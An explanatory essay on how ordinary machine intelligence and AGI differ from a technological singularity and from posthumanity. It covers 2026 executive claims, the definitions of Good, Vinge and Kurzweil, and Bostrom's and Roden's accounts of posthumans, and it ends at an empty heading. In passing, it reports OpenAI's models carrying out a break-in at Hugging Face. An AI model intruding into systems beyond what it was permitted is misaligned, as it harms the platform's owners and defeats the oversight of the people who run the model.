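# What Distinguishes Ordinary Machine Intelligence from a Posthuman Transition or a Technological Singularity

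## The question and the terms it uses

Machine intelligence is the capacity of computer programs to do things that take thought when people do them, such as answering questions, writing software or proving theorems. A technological singularity is a hypothesised break in history that accelerating technology would bring about, usually through machines more intelligent than people. A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or made by them, that is no longer human in some specified respect. Mathematicians, philosophers and novelists had discussed these ideas long before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The ideas became publicly disputed in 2026 because the heads of several AI companies began to say that the thresholds had been crossed or soon would be.

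### The statements of 2026

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said in January that "we have entered the singularity" (Kahn, 2026, *Welcome to the singularity*). But the year's argument developed in March around a different term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means a system about as capable as people across nearly all cognitive tasks. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, how far off AGI was, and described it as a system that could start, grow and run a company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI" (NDTV, *'I Think We've Achieved AGI'*).

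Huang's answer was narrower than it sounded. He pointed out that Fridman had said a billion and "didn't say forever", a caveat that Jacobs (2026) finds telling in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*. Huang was imagining a program that launches an app that becomes a sudden hit and fades within months. He put the odds of 100,000 such programs building another Nvidia at zero.

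On 19 May Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, closed Google's developer conference by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". A few hours later, in Semafor's interview *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he said that the word, as he interprets it, "means the era that we're in". The two remarks are hard to reconcile, because "foothills" implies that the singularity is still ahead.

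Musk returned to the subject on 22 July, posting "We are in the Singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he was replying to a post about recent AI advances, including a break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 25 July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He had been more cautious in his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". Musk's post, which Shivam reproduces in *AI singularity explained*, came three days before the podcast, although some accounts describe Musk as agreeing with Altman.

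Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the claim at greater length on 17 October, in a lecture to economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. "The singularity is here," he wrote in the text of the lecture, which he published two days later in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He based the claim mainly on what AI systems had begun to contribute to science.

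Researchers had already objected in July. When a reporter asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, whether the singularity had arrived, he said, "No, and nor does Altman." Russell cited Altman's own forecast that AI would be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. TechCentral (2026) also quotes Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity".

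Both replies depend on how "singularity" is defined. Yampolskiy told Popular Science that the whole point of a singularity is that machines take over science and engineering, after which progress is too quick for people to follow. Fast progress that people still direct would not qualify. Russell's reply also depends on machines doing the research. Neither reply has much force against someone who uses the word for a period of unusually fast change, which may be all Altman meant. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports a complaint by the psychologist Gary Marcus that none of the executives had "actually defined what they mean". That was fair in the summer, but in October Clark gave a definition in which AI speeds up science and technology as a whole until people find it hard to keep up. He quoted the writer Vernor Vinge, who made the term popular in 1993, but his own wording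 leaves out Vinge's condition that greater-than-human intelligence drives the progress.

The claims grew in late November, after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) quotes Musk's response of 22 November as "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and sceptic, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions. On the same day Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, which still described the proof as unverified.

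Eight days later, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called on AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They added that they would rather not build superintelligence at all than build it by giving up humanity's control of its own future. Their statement presupposes that nobody has built superintelligence yet.

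Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay within hours of them. According to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), he holds that full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding and the successor does the same, does not yet exist but may soon. Clark and Amodei both co-founded Anthropic, and they made their statements six weeks apart. The statements are consistent only if a singularity can begin before full recursive self-improvement does, which Russell and Yampolskiy would dispute. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that Altman spoke on 1 December of a "new renaissance".

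### Models, conversational systems, agents and robots

Most of the systems in this dispute contain a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are random at the start of training. The training software feeds in a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It repeats this through more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes.

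Training lowers the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the true next token. The exponential of that average is the model's perplexity. A model that gave every true token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, which is the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely tokens. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI recently published a record of how its models' perplexity had improved over time and proposed the measure as one way of pacing the industry.

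Further training teaches the model to be useful as well as to predict. The model writes whole answers, people or automatic checkers grade them, and the software adjusts the weights to favour the kinds of answer that scored well. The company then puts the model into service with its weights fixed. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter emphasize this in their reply to Altman, *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (University of Sydney, 2026), pointing out that the model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards. A model seems to remember a long exchange because the surrounding software gives it the earlier text again at each turn. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, compares working with such a system to having a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom every day is the first day in the job.

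Fixed weights are weaker evidence than Riemer and Peter suggest, because the weights are fixed only within one version of a model. Developers can train the next version on records of what the last one did, and new versions come quickly. Anthropic released frontier models about 60 days apart on average in 2026, according to the Forbes figures that Shivam cites. A product name such as Claude therefore covers a series of models, each with fixed weights, and the series can change a great deal within a year.

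A conversational system is a program that answers in natural language. Today it is usually a language model trained to respond to requests, together with software that stores the conversation and feeds it back into the model with each new user message. ChatGPT is the best-known example.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The software around the model, which engineers call a harness, gives it a goal and a list of allowed actions, such as searching the web, running a program or editing a file. The model outputs a request for one of these actions. The harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the model outputs a message that it has finished or the loop reaches a limit. Simple steps can add up to an impressive result. At its May conference, Google showed its Antigravity 2.0 product building a computer operating system for under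 $1,000, a job that Semafor says would once have taken teams of engineers months.

Riemer and Peter observe that an agent's goal is kept outside the model and has to be supplied again at every cycle, and they conclude that such systems have no goals of their own. They are right about where the instruction is, but this doesn't show what tendencies training has put into the weights, and those tendencies also affect what the agent does with an instruction.

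A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves in them under the control of a program. The program may be very simple, so an arm in a car factory that repeats one weld all day is a robot with almost no intelligence. A language model that proves theorems is not a robot, because it has no body. Self-driving cars fall between these two cases, and Alphabet's car company Waymo is testing models that would help its vehicles anticipate unusual situations. The distinction between agents and robots has also begun to get less clear, since AI systems can increasingly operate laboratory equipment remotely, as Clark told his audience in Bangkok.

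### How capable is general, and how capable is super?

AGI has a reasonably stable core meaning, but people set the bar at very different heights. Fridman's version required one job, and Huang could say yes by taking the job to be a brief commercial success. NDTV's *Google's AI Boss Hints Bots May Surpass Human Intelligence Soon* sets the standard at matching or surpassing people across virtually all cognitive tasks. Marcus and the AI researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks that a system would have to do as well as the best human experts. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* says the list includes Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. Hardly any human could meet that standard in one field, let alone in every field on the list. The bar is well above "about as capable as people", so a system could fail the test and still be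 an AGI in the usual sense.

Superintelligence means a system far more capable than the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The definition requires both a very high level of ability and breadth. In their November exchange, Musk cited an extraordinary proof in a single field, and LeCun replied with the example of driving, which most seventeen-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice. One proof cannot establish breadth, and Musk's post gave no other evidence. This is true even if driving is excluded because it is partly a physical skill and the definition covers only cognitive ones.

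### Three claims in one word

When people argue about whether "it" has arrived, they may mean that machines are now intelligent in the general way that people are, that a singularity has begun, or that something posthuman has come into existence. Musk's November post combined the first two claims. Vinge's 1993 essay already had the singularity in its title and "the Post-Human Era" in its subtitle. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who took up the term in 2005, added that people would merge with their computers. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that the industry deliberately confuses the singularity with AGI and with the idea of uploading a mind into silicon. His claim about motive is hard to test, but the confusion is clear. It is also possible to accept one of these claims and reject another. Huang says that AGI is here but has dismissed talk of the singularity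 as "made up".

Three imagined versions of a hospital illustrate the distinction. In the first, the hospital installs software that reads scans, handles disputes with insurers, plans rotas and drafts research papers as well as any of the staff. Every few years, human engineers release a slightly better one. The software is intelligent by any ordinary standard, but people still set the pace of improvement, and everyone at the hospital is still human.

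In the second version the hospital has no such software. Elsewhere, narrow programs that could not hold a conversation or plan a rota design better chips and better drug-screening programs, which in turn design better ones, until treatments arrive faster than any doctor can read about them. Anyone who takes a singularity to mean that AI drives change faster than people can follow would have to say that one has begun, with no AGI anywhere in the story. (Vinge would not, given his condition about greater-than-human intelligence.)

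In the third, computing and medicine advance no faster than before, but over many years surgeons gradually replace a patient's failing brain tissue with implants, until she has senses and a lifespan that no human has had. She is posthuman in those respects, though neither AGI nor a singularity has occurred. Some would dispute calling her posthuman. Kurzweil says in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans", while the philosopher Susan Schneider warns in the same piece that after too many changes the person who remains may not be you.

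People judge these claims by several criteria. Some look for humanlike conversation, a human form or consciousness. Others look for ability beyond the human range, in one field or in nearly all of them. Another criterion is self-improvement, meaning that AI does the essential work of building better AI. This raises the question of compounding returns, or whether each gain makes the next one come sooner. The remaining criteria are discontinuity, scale and independence from human control. Discontinuity means a real break in the course of events rather than a steep but steady climb. Scale is how much of science, the economy and daily life has to change. Independence from human control covers both whether a system pursues its own goals and whether people can still stop it.

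## What a technological singularity is

The executives who announced a singularity in 2026 used a word that writers on technology had applied to quite different things since 1958. Most of the later definitions go back to the mathematician John von Neumann, the statistician I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge or Ray Kurzweil.

### Von Neumann's singularity and Good's machine

The source for von Neumann's view is an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, in which Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

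This is Ulam's summary, though writers often print it as von Neumann's own statement, and Ulam doesn't say who put it that way. It doesn't mention intelligent machines, and the sentence before it concerns von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose interest in science. Vinge pointed out in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) nevertheless credits von Neumann with calling the intelligence explosion a singularity.

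In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. The computer scientist Amnon Eden instead traces the word to black holes. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (Eden 2016) compares the future to the region behind an event horizon, from which no light reaches an outside observer. That origin fits later writers better than it fits Ulam, a mathematician writing for mathematicians. On either account, the word meant a place where extrapolation fails, and no quantity had to become infinite.

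*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which many writers date to 1965, introduced intelligent machines to the discussion. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations of the passage omit this condition.

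Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before the twentieth century ended. He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't count against his definition. The definition requires superiority in all intellectual activities, which is more than his argument needs, because the step to an explosion relies only on superiority in designing machines. A program that was brilliant at building AI but hopeless at law would be enough. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* presents Good's idea in this narrower setting, where AI automates the research that improves AI. Whether an explosion would follow is a separate question from what Good meant by one.

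### Vinge's greater-than-human intelligence

Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, presented his essay at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He defined the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality ...", which would result from the creation "of entities with greater than human intelligence".

He saw four routes to it. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. A person might become so closely connected to a computer that they count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Only the first route is artificial intelligence in the usual sense, and the biological route needs no AI.

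Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification". He expected it to be much easier than AI, since its developers start from a mind that already works. His suggestions were often modest, such as letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. He also thought the internet, used as a combined tool of people and machines, "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

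All four routes end in superhuman intelligence, which Vinge called "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he wrote, there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". So Vinge would not call it a singularity if human engineers doubled the world's technology every year using tools no more intelligent than themselves.

He said that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described signs that it was approaching. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, until only a small and shrinking elite had truly productive jobs. Radical ideas would become commonplace sooner. When he began writing, they had taken decades to spread, but by 1993 the delay seemed to him more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination. Science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the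 future", and he expected other creative people to run into it. The event would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, who would have thought they were "just tweaking some parameters".

These signs are weaker evidence of a coming singularity than they seem. Ordinary automation also removes skilled jobs, and better communications spread ideas faster whether or not anything superhuman is coming. Someone who saw all of Vinge's symptoms could not tell whether the singularity or only the glut of riches lay ahead.

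Vinge also wrote that if the singularity failed to arrive, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the growing complexity of chip design. Progress did not level off then, although the difficulty he described was real. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) reports that Moore's law, the observation that chip capacity doubles about every two years, held between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell eighteen-fold and the industry had to make up the difference with labour and capital.

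### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Kurzweil argues from a trend, whereas Good and Vinge argue from a kind of mind. He makes his case in *The Singularity Is Near: When Humans Transcend Biology* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI* (2024). He dates the singularity to 2045, according to the entry on the term at LessWrong, a discussion site.

The trend rests on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, and *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) summarises his reasoning. Each stage of evolution produces methods that help create the next, so progress is exponential. As a process becomes more effective, people put more resources into it, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. Kurzweil applies this to biological evolution and to technology, which he regards as its continuation. Any particular method, such as shrinking transistors,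 eventually reaches its limits, but then a new method replaces it and growth resumes.

Let *W* be the world's knowledge and *V* the speed at which technology improves. If *V* is proportional to *W*, and *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*, then knowledge grows in proportion to itself and has a fixed doubling time. Kurzweil then adds computing resources, *N*, which grow exponentially on their own, and makes the growth of knowledge proportional to *V* × *N*. The growth rate of knowledge then rises in proportion to *N*, which produces double exponential growth. If knowledge were growing at 10 per cent a year and computing resources doubled annually, the growth rate would be 20 per cent after one year and 80 per cent after three.

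Even this curve is smooth and finite on every date, including in 2045, so the year must come from a threshold that Kurzweil picks on the curve, and a different threshold would give a different year. Sandberg also objects that Kurzweil lets computing resources grow at their own steady pace, although greater knowledge would presumably help people build more computers. With any such feedback, the formula does reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil considered such faster growth and tentatively ruled it out because he found infinite information so unlikely.

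In Kurzweil's singularity, people become the superhuman minds by merging with machines. This makes it different in kind from Good's, in which machines surpass people. Eden complains that people constantly confuse the two scenarios and that this has obscured the debate, since writers often present the machine version as a threat and usually present the merger as a triumph. Vinge is an exception, because he had hoped that intelligence amplification would be the safer path but gave up that hope, partly because it might create "a rather sinister elite".

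### The three schools and their quarrels

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (then called the Singularity Institute), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the theory and dangers of AI, sorted these ideas into three schools. He gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

Accelerating change is Kurzweil's school of thought. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, which forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive.

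The event horizon view of the singularity comes from Vinge. Its core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind from one that merely has more gadgets. In the strong version, nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as intelligent, and the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable.

Yudkowsky placed himself, with Good, in the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop, because smarter minds are better at making smarter minds. Its strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, much as each splitting atom in a growing nuclear chain reaction causes more than one other to split. Intelligence then rises rapidly until it reaches physical limits.

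The three core claims are compatible and support one another, but their strong versions conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extrapolates Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the world of 2099. This forecast contradicts the strong event-horizon view, which holds that nothing after that arrival can be predicted. It also contradicts the strong explosion view, because it assumes that progress will keep to a pace set by human engineers even after machines that think far faster have taken over the work. The strong explosion and event-horizon views are also hard to reconcile, because if the future after superhuman AI is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can justifiably predict that intelligence will rise rapidly to its physical limits.

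Kurzweil and Vinge both dated the arrival of the singularity, but they differed on whether anyone can foresee what follows. Kurzweil describes it in some detail, down to the end of disease and ageing. Vinge thought nobody could foresee it, though he didn't keep strictly to that view. He guessed that superhuman minds would exchange thoughts at far higher bandwidth than speech allows, and that they might copy and merge parts of themselves. He seems to have held the core claim of his school more firmly than its strong claim, that the future after the singularity is unforeseeable.

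### A quantity, its acceleration and a break

The essay volume *Singularity Hypotheses* looked for what the schools' definitions have in common. Its introduction (Eden, Steinhart, Pearce and colleagues, 2012) calls the singularity "an event or phase that will radically change human civilization". Thorstad follows this introduction in dividing any singularity hypothesis into three components: a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The table applies this scheme to the four older definitions and to the one that Jack Clark of Anthropic gave in October 2026.

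| Definition | Quantity | How its growth accelerates | Discontinuity | What it requires of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, in Ulam's report | Technology and changes in the way of life | It is "ever accelerating"; no mechanism given | Human affairs cannot go on as before | Nothing |
| Good | Intelligence of machines | Each machine designs a better one | Machines leave human intelligence far behind | A machine far better than anyone at all intellectual work |
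| Vinge | Intelligence, and the progress it drives | New minds create abler minds in less and less time | Existing models fail and the human era ends | Superhuman AI on one route, none on the biological route |
| Kurzweil | Technology, especially computing | Growth is exponential and its rate also rises | People merge with machines and outgrow their biology | Machines that can extend a human mind |
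| Clark | Science and technology as a whole | AI speeds up research | People find it hard to keep up | A large contribution to research, not necessarily superhuman |

Clark's definition is closest to von Neumann's but adds AI as the cause. Neither requires a mind greater than a human one, so the same events could count as a singularity under Clark's definition but not under Good's.

The entries in the acceleration column depend on how growth is measured. A quantity that doubles every year adds more each year than the year before, but its percentage growth stays the same. Thorstad points out that people usually measure growth in percentages, and by that measure exponential growth is not accelerating. The simple version of Kurzweil's law therefore does not satisfy the scheme, and only the version with a rising growth rate does.

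The entries under discontinuity are the least exact. None of these writers says how much of human life has to change, or how to recognise when affairs "could not continue". Thorstad tries to supply a threshold for the version he argues against, which is close to Good's. He says growth must continue until artificial agents control humanity's fate, and he quotes Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level of general intelligence. This threshold is more specific, but readers can use it only if someone can define what a thousand times human intelligence would be.

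Eden later narrowed the scheme by replacing the open "quantity" with superintelligence. He said the earlier definition had left superintelligence out only because it seemed to be implied. He claims that all careful accounts of a singularity by mid-century combine superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. But he takes his "canonical definition" of the discontinuity from von Neumann, whose singularity includes no superintelligence. The broader scheme is better for comparing what people have proposed.

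### Definitions that fit badly

Even the broader scheme leaves out some meanings of the term. Sandberg found nine in the literature, of which only five correspond roughly to Yudkowsky's schools, with self-improving technology and the emergence of superintelligence counted separately.

Some writers see the singularity as a change of organisation, like single cells joining to form animals. Francis Heylighen expects humanity and its technology to become parts of a global superorganism. Others see it as a crisis of complexity. In one model, cities grow faster than exponentially until they run short of resources, and only a major innovation can postpone collapse. Each innovation postpones it for less time than the last, so innovations have to come ever faster.

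Another group puts the singularity at the moment when progress stops speeding up. Suppose that there is a limit, *K*, to what can be known, and that knowledge *X* grows at a rate proportional to *X* × (*K* − *X*). Growth is nearly exponential while *X* is small, peaks at the singularity, when *X* reaches half of *K*, and then slows. D. J. LePoire fitted such a curve to the history of physics and found that its midpoint fell in 1925, so on his model the singularity in physics is already over. Yudkowsky rejects this definition because it picks out a point on a curve without giving any reason why that point should matter.

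What Sandberg calls a linear singularity has the opposite problem. Human intelligence stays where it is while machine intelligence rises at a constant rate. For a long time people hardly notice the rise, because they are poor at telling one degree of subhuman intelligence from another. Then the machines pass through the rather narrow human range and keep going. To the people watching, this would look like a sudden leap, and it would produce superintelligence and probably a break in history. But it would lack acceleration, one of the three components that Eden regards as essential.

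A last meaning is infinite progress in a finite time. Hardly anyone defends it, but critics sometimes attack it on the grounds that nothing physical can become infinite. Sandberg answers that when a formula goes to infinity, it usually means the formula no longer applies at that point. Newton's theory of gravity also produces infinities, and physicists don't discard it for that reason.

### Is the word empty?

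Gary Marcus had good reason to complain in the summer of 2026 that the executives had not defined their term, since it has so many meanings. The complaint is old. Sandberg mentions critics who wanted to drop the word, and Eden (2010) asked contributors to a Munich conference what exactly the hypothesis claims, what, if anything, is accelerating, and whether any evidence could refute it.

Each version of the singularity can still be stated and checked separately, as past forecasts show to some extent. The clearest example is a 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, which fitted world population to a curve that reached infinity in 2026. The curve had matched past data well, but actual population began to fall behind it after 1970, and demographers now expect population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The model's prediction was specific enough to be checked, and it was wrong.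 Vinge's forecast can be tested similarly in 2030, when the period he gave ends.

Other versions have been harder to settle, even with data. Theodore Modis collected turning points in the history of life and technology and fitted them to a curve that is about to slow down. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major shifts doubles every decade. In reply, Modis attacked Kurzweil's method and the independence of the data. Sandberg thinks this kind of evidence is generally weak, because people remember recent events better than remote ones and can easily choose turning points that suit the expected answer. One equation for the dates of great leaps in human thought, based on five data points, converges on 2053.

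As Sandberg observes, neither the intelligence explosion nor the event horizon has to grow out of a long trend, so past trends can do even less to confirm or refute them. Both ideas are still meaningful. An explosion in Good's sense requires machines that design better machines, and people can look for those in the laboratories where they would appear. The event horizon is harder to define because its strong form doesn't specify who would fail to predict what.

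So the complaint is fair when speakers use the word without choosing a meaning, but it doesn't discredit the word itself. Demis Hassabis equated the singularity with the present era without naming a quantity or a break, and it is hard to think of evidence that could prove him wrong. Clark's version could be tested by measuring the pace of science, finding out how much of any increase AI had caused, and deciding how far behind people must fall before they count as unable to keep up.

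## What it means for a being or a society to be posthuman

"Posthuman", like "singularity", has no settled meaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written at length in favour of becoming posthuman, has some sympathy with people who think the word causes more confusion than clarity. He has given one definition for a single being and another for the condition of a whole society, both based on how far something exceeds present human limits. The philosopher David Roden instead defines the word by independence from human beings and everything they have built. Critical posthumanism, a school in the humanities, applies it to the way people already live with technology.

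### Bostrom's posthuman being

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a general capacity "greatly exceeding the maximum attainable by any current human being" without new technology. He lists three general capacities. Healthspan is the ability to stay healthy, active and productive in mind and body. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, and special faculties such as appreciating music or humour. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people.

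A being is posthuman if it surpasses the most capable people alive in at least one capacity. A drug that gave everyone a champion's memory would disrupt schools, but it wouldn't make anyone posthuman. Someone with an ordinary mind who stayed fit for 400 years would qualify.

Bostrom imagines one person becoming posthuman gradually. At first her knee heals, she concentrates better and she takes up the saxophone, all within the natural human range. Much later she celebrates her 170th birthday and talks with her friends, in a language that grew out of English, about things no unaltered human could think. She has become posthuman somewhere in between, but the definition sets no exact threshold because Bostrom puts no number on "greatly exceeding".

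The definition doesn't mention ancestry either. Taken literally, it might include a Greenland shark, which can live for more than two centuries, if the shark counted as productive. Bostrom clearly has in mind people who change and new beings that people create, but his wording doesn't restrict the definition to them.

He also argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive. Neither claim is part of the definition, and he accepts that other posthuman lives would be wretched.

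### Bostrom's posthuman condition

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, applies the word to societies. A society is in a posthuman condition if at least one of the following is true:

- Its population is greater than 1 trillion.
- Its life expectancy is greater than 500 years.
- A large fraction of its people have cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum.
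- Most people have near-complete control over what their senses take in, most of the time.
- Psychological suffering has become rare.
- Some other change has occurred that is as large or as profound as one of these.

A trillion people is about 120 times the present population, and a life expectancy of 500 years is more than seven times the world figure of 67 that Bostrom gives. The cognitive threshold would be two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points, above the most intelligent person alive, though the IQ scale may not be meaningful at that level.

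Bostrom admits that the list is vague and arbitrary. The last item is the vaguest, because any change that a reader considers big enough satisfies it. Even the exact figures depend on the starting point. By Bostrom's estimates, the human population has grown more than a thousandfold since the hunter-gatherers of 10,000 years ago. That is proportionally far more than a rise from today's population to a trillion, yet he treats it as a change within the human condition.

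A society can meet this definition without containing any posthuman beings. A trillion people with ordinary bodies and minds living in space colonies, for example, would be in a posthuman condition. Bostrom intends this, since he is describing a level of technological or economic development, which doesn't require anyone to alter human nature. Conversely, a single healthy 400-year-old in today's world would be a posthuman being, but would still be living in a human condition.

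### Roden's disconnection thesis

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) objects to definitions like Bostrom's, which identify posthumans by their enhanced capacities. Our descendants, he points out, might gain abilities for which we have no concept while losing some that we prize. He imagines beings who share their thoughts directly, in a rich form without words. They might lose language, and with it the kind of belief that a sentence can express. It isn't clear that this would be an enhancement, but such beings could be too different from us to count as human. Roden's other example, the Borg of *Star Trek*, is a weaker counterexample. The Borg suppress the agency of each drone, but the collective has great cognitive powers, so it would meet Bostrom's definition if it counts as one being.

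Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, starts from what he calls speculative posthumanism, the claim that descendants of present humans could cease to be human through a history of technical change. He separates this from transhumanism, the ethical view that people should use technology to overcome human limitations. Speculative posthumanism is only the claim that posthumans are possible, so a person who dreads them can accept it.

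Roden explains "cease to be human" in terms of a planet-wide system that humans belong to, which he calls the Wide Human. It consists of people together with their tools, languages, cities and institutions. He argues that the biological species has never existed apart from such things. Dairy farming, for example, favoured genes that let adults digest milk, so a technology changed the bodies of the farmers' descendants. People can add numbers of any size only because they have learned written numerals and routines such as long division. In turn, a city or a financial market would fail without people, much as an animal would without its organs. Anything that relies on the Wide Human to keep functioning, and contributes to it in some degree, is part of it, including pets, mobile phones and toothbrushes.

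Something is a wide human descendant if a part of the Wide Human, or another wide human descendant, produced it through a technical process. Suppose engineers build a program, the program designs a robot, and the robot builds a second robot that no person has ever seen. All three are wide human descendants, as are cloned children, synthetic organisms and uploaded minds.

Under Roden's disconnection thesis, a wide human descendant is posthuman if and only if it has stopped belonging to the Wide Human because of technical alteration, or is a wide descendant of something that has. Roden says such things have gone "feral". In 2013 he said that no existing AI had done this, because people had to build, maintain and power it.

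As it stands, the definition would count a discarded phone as posthuman, since the phone no longer does anything for people. Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, excludes such cases by requiring posthumans to be agents, a condition he had developed in his book *Posthuman Life* (2014). An agent in this sense only has to maintain itself with some degree of what Roden calls functional autonomy, the capacity to exploit its surroundings to survive. It does not need a conscience or language.

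The thesis doesn't depend on a human essence, meaning a property that all people have and all posthumans lack. Roden regards this as an advantage, because nobody has established what the essence is. The bioethicist Nicholas Agar also avoids essences by treating posthumans as a new species that can no longer breed with ordinary humans. Roden replies that this test doesn't apply to machines or anything else that doesn't reproduce sexually.

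### Why Roden thinks nobody can describe posthumans in advance

The definition specifies where posthumans stand in relation to the human system and leaves their other properties open. Roden thinks nobody can know those properties beforehand, because many unrelated technologies might cause a disconnection and the only sure proof that a technology is feasible is a working prototype. He also expects disconnection to be "diachronically emergent", meaning that it would result from a process over time and nobody could deduce it from the initial state. Observers would have to let the process run, but after seeing one disconnection they could predict others of the same type.

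Roden disputes the claim that any mind must experience time and objects roughly as people do, which would make at least that much about posthumans predictable. He points to what he calls dark phenomenology, features of experience that a person has without being able to describe or understand them. For instance, time seems to flow continuously, but nobody can inspect the flow finely enough to know that it does. If people cannot discover the structure of their own experience by having it, they cannot say what structure every other mind's experience must have.

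Posthumans would not necessarily be incomprehensible to humans, and Roden's view of this has shifted. Roden (2011) used the name "disconnection thesis" for the possibility that humans could not understand or evaluate posthuman lives. By 2013 the name referred to leaving the Wide Human, and he saw no reason to think that humans would be unable, in principle, to understand posthumans. The technology that produced posthumans might also produce go-betweens who could think in both ways. In 2018 he again stressed how alien posthumans might be. He imagined a "hyperplastic" agent that could alter any detail of its own structure. It would have no use for ideas such as belief and desire because it could not work out what it would believe after its next change.

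Roden's definition makes some description of posthuman life possible, though his argument shows that nobody should expect a detailed one. Anything that maintains itself outside the human system must have a supply of energy and materials and some means of repair, and engineers can study how hard those would be to get.

*Posthuman Life* reaches the uncomfortable ethical conclusion that, if people can judge posthumans only after some exist, those who want to judge them have an interest in making some or becoming posthuman themselves. Caution offers little help, because nobody would know which technologies to be cautious about. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* compares the situation to crossing a bridge and noticing only after reaching the far side.

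### Objections to the thesis

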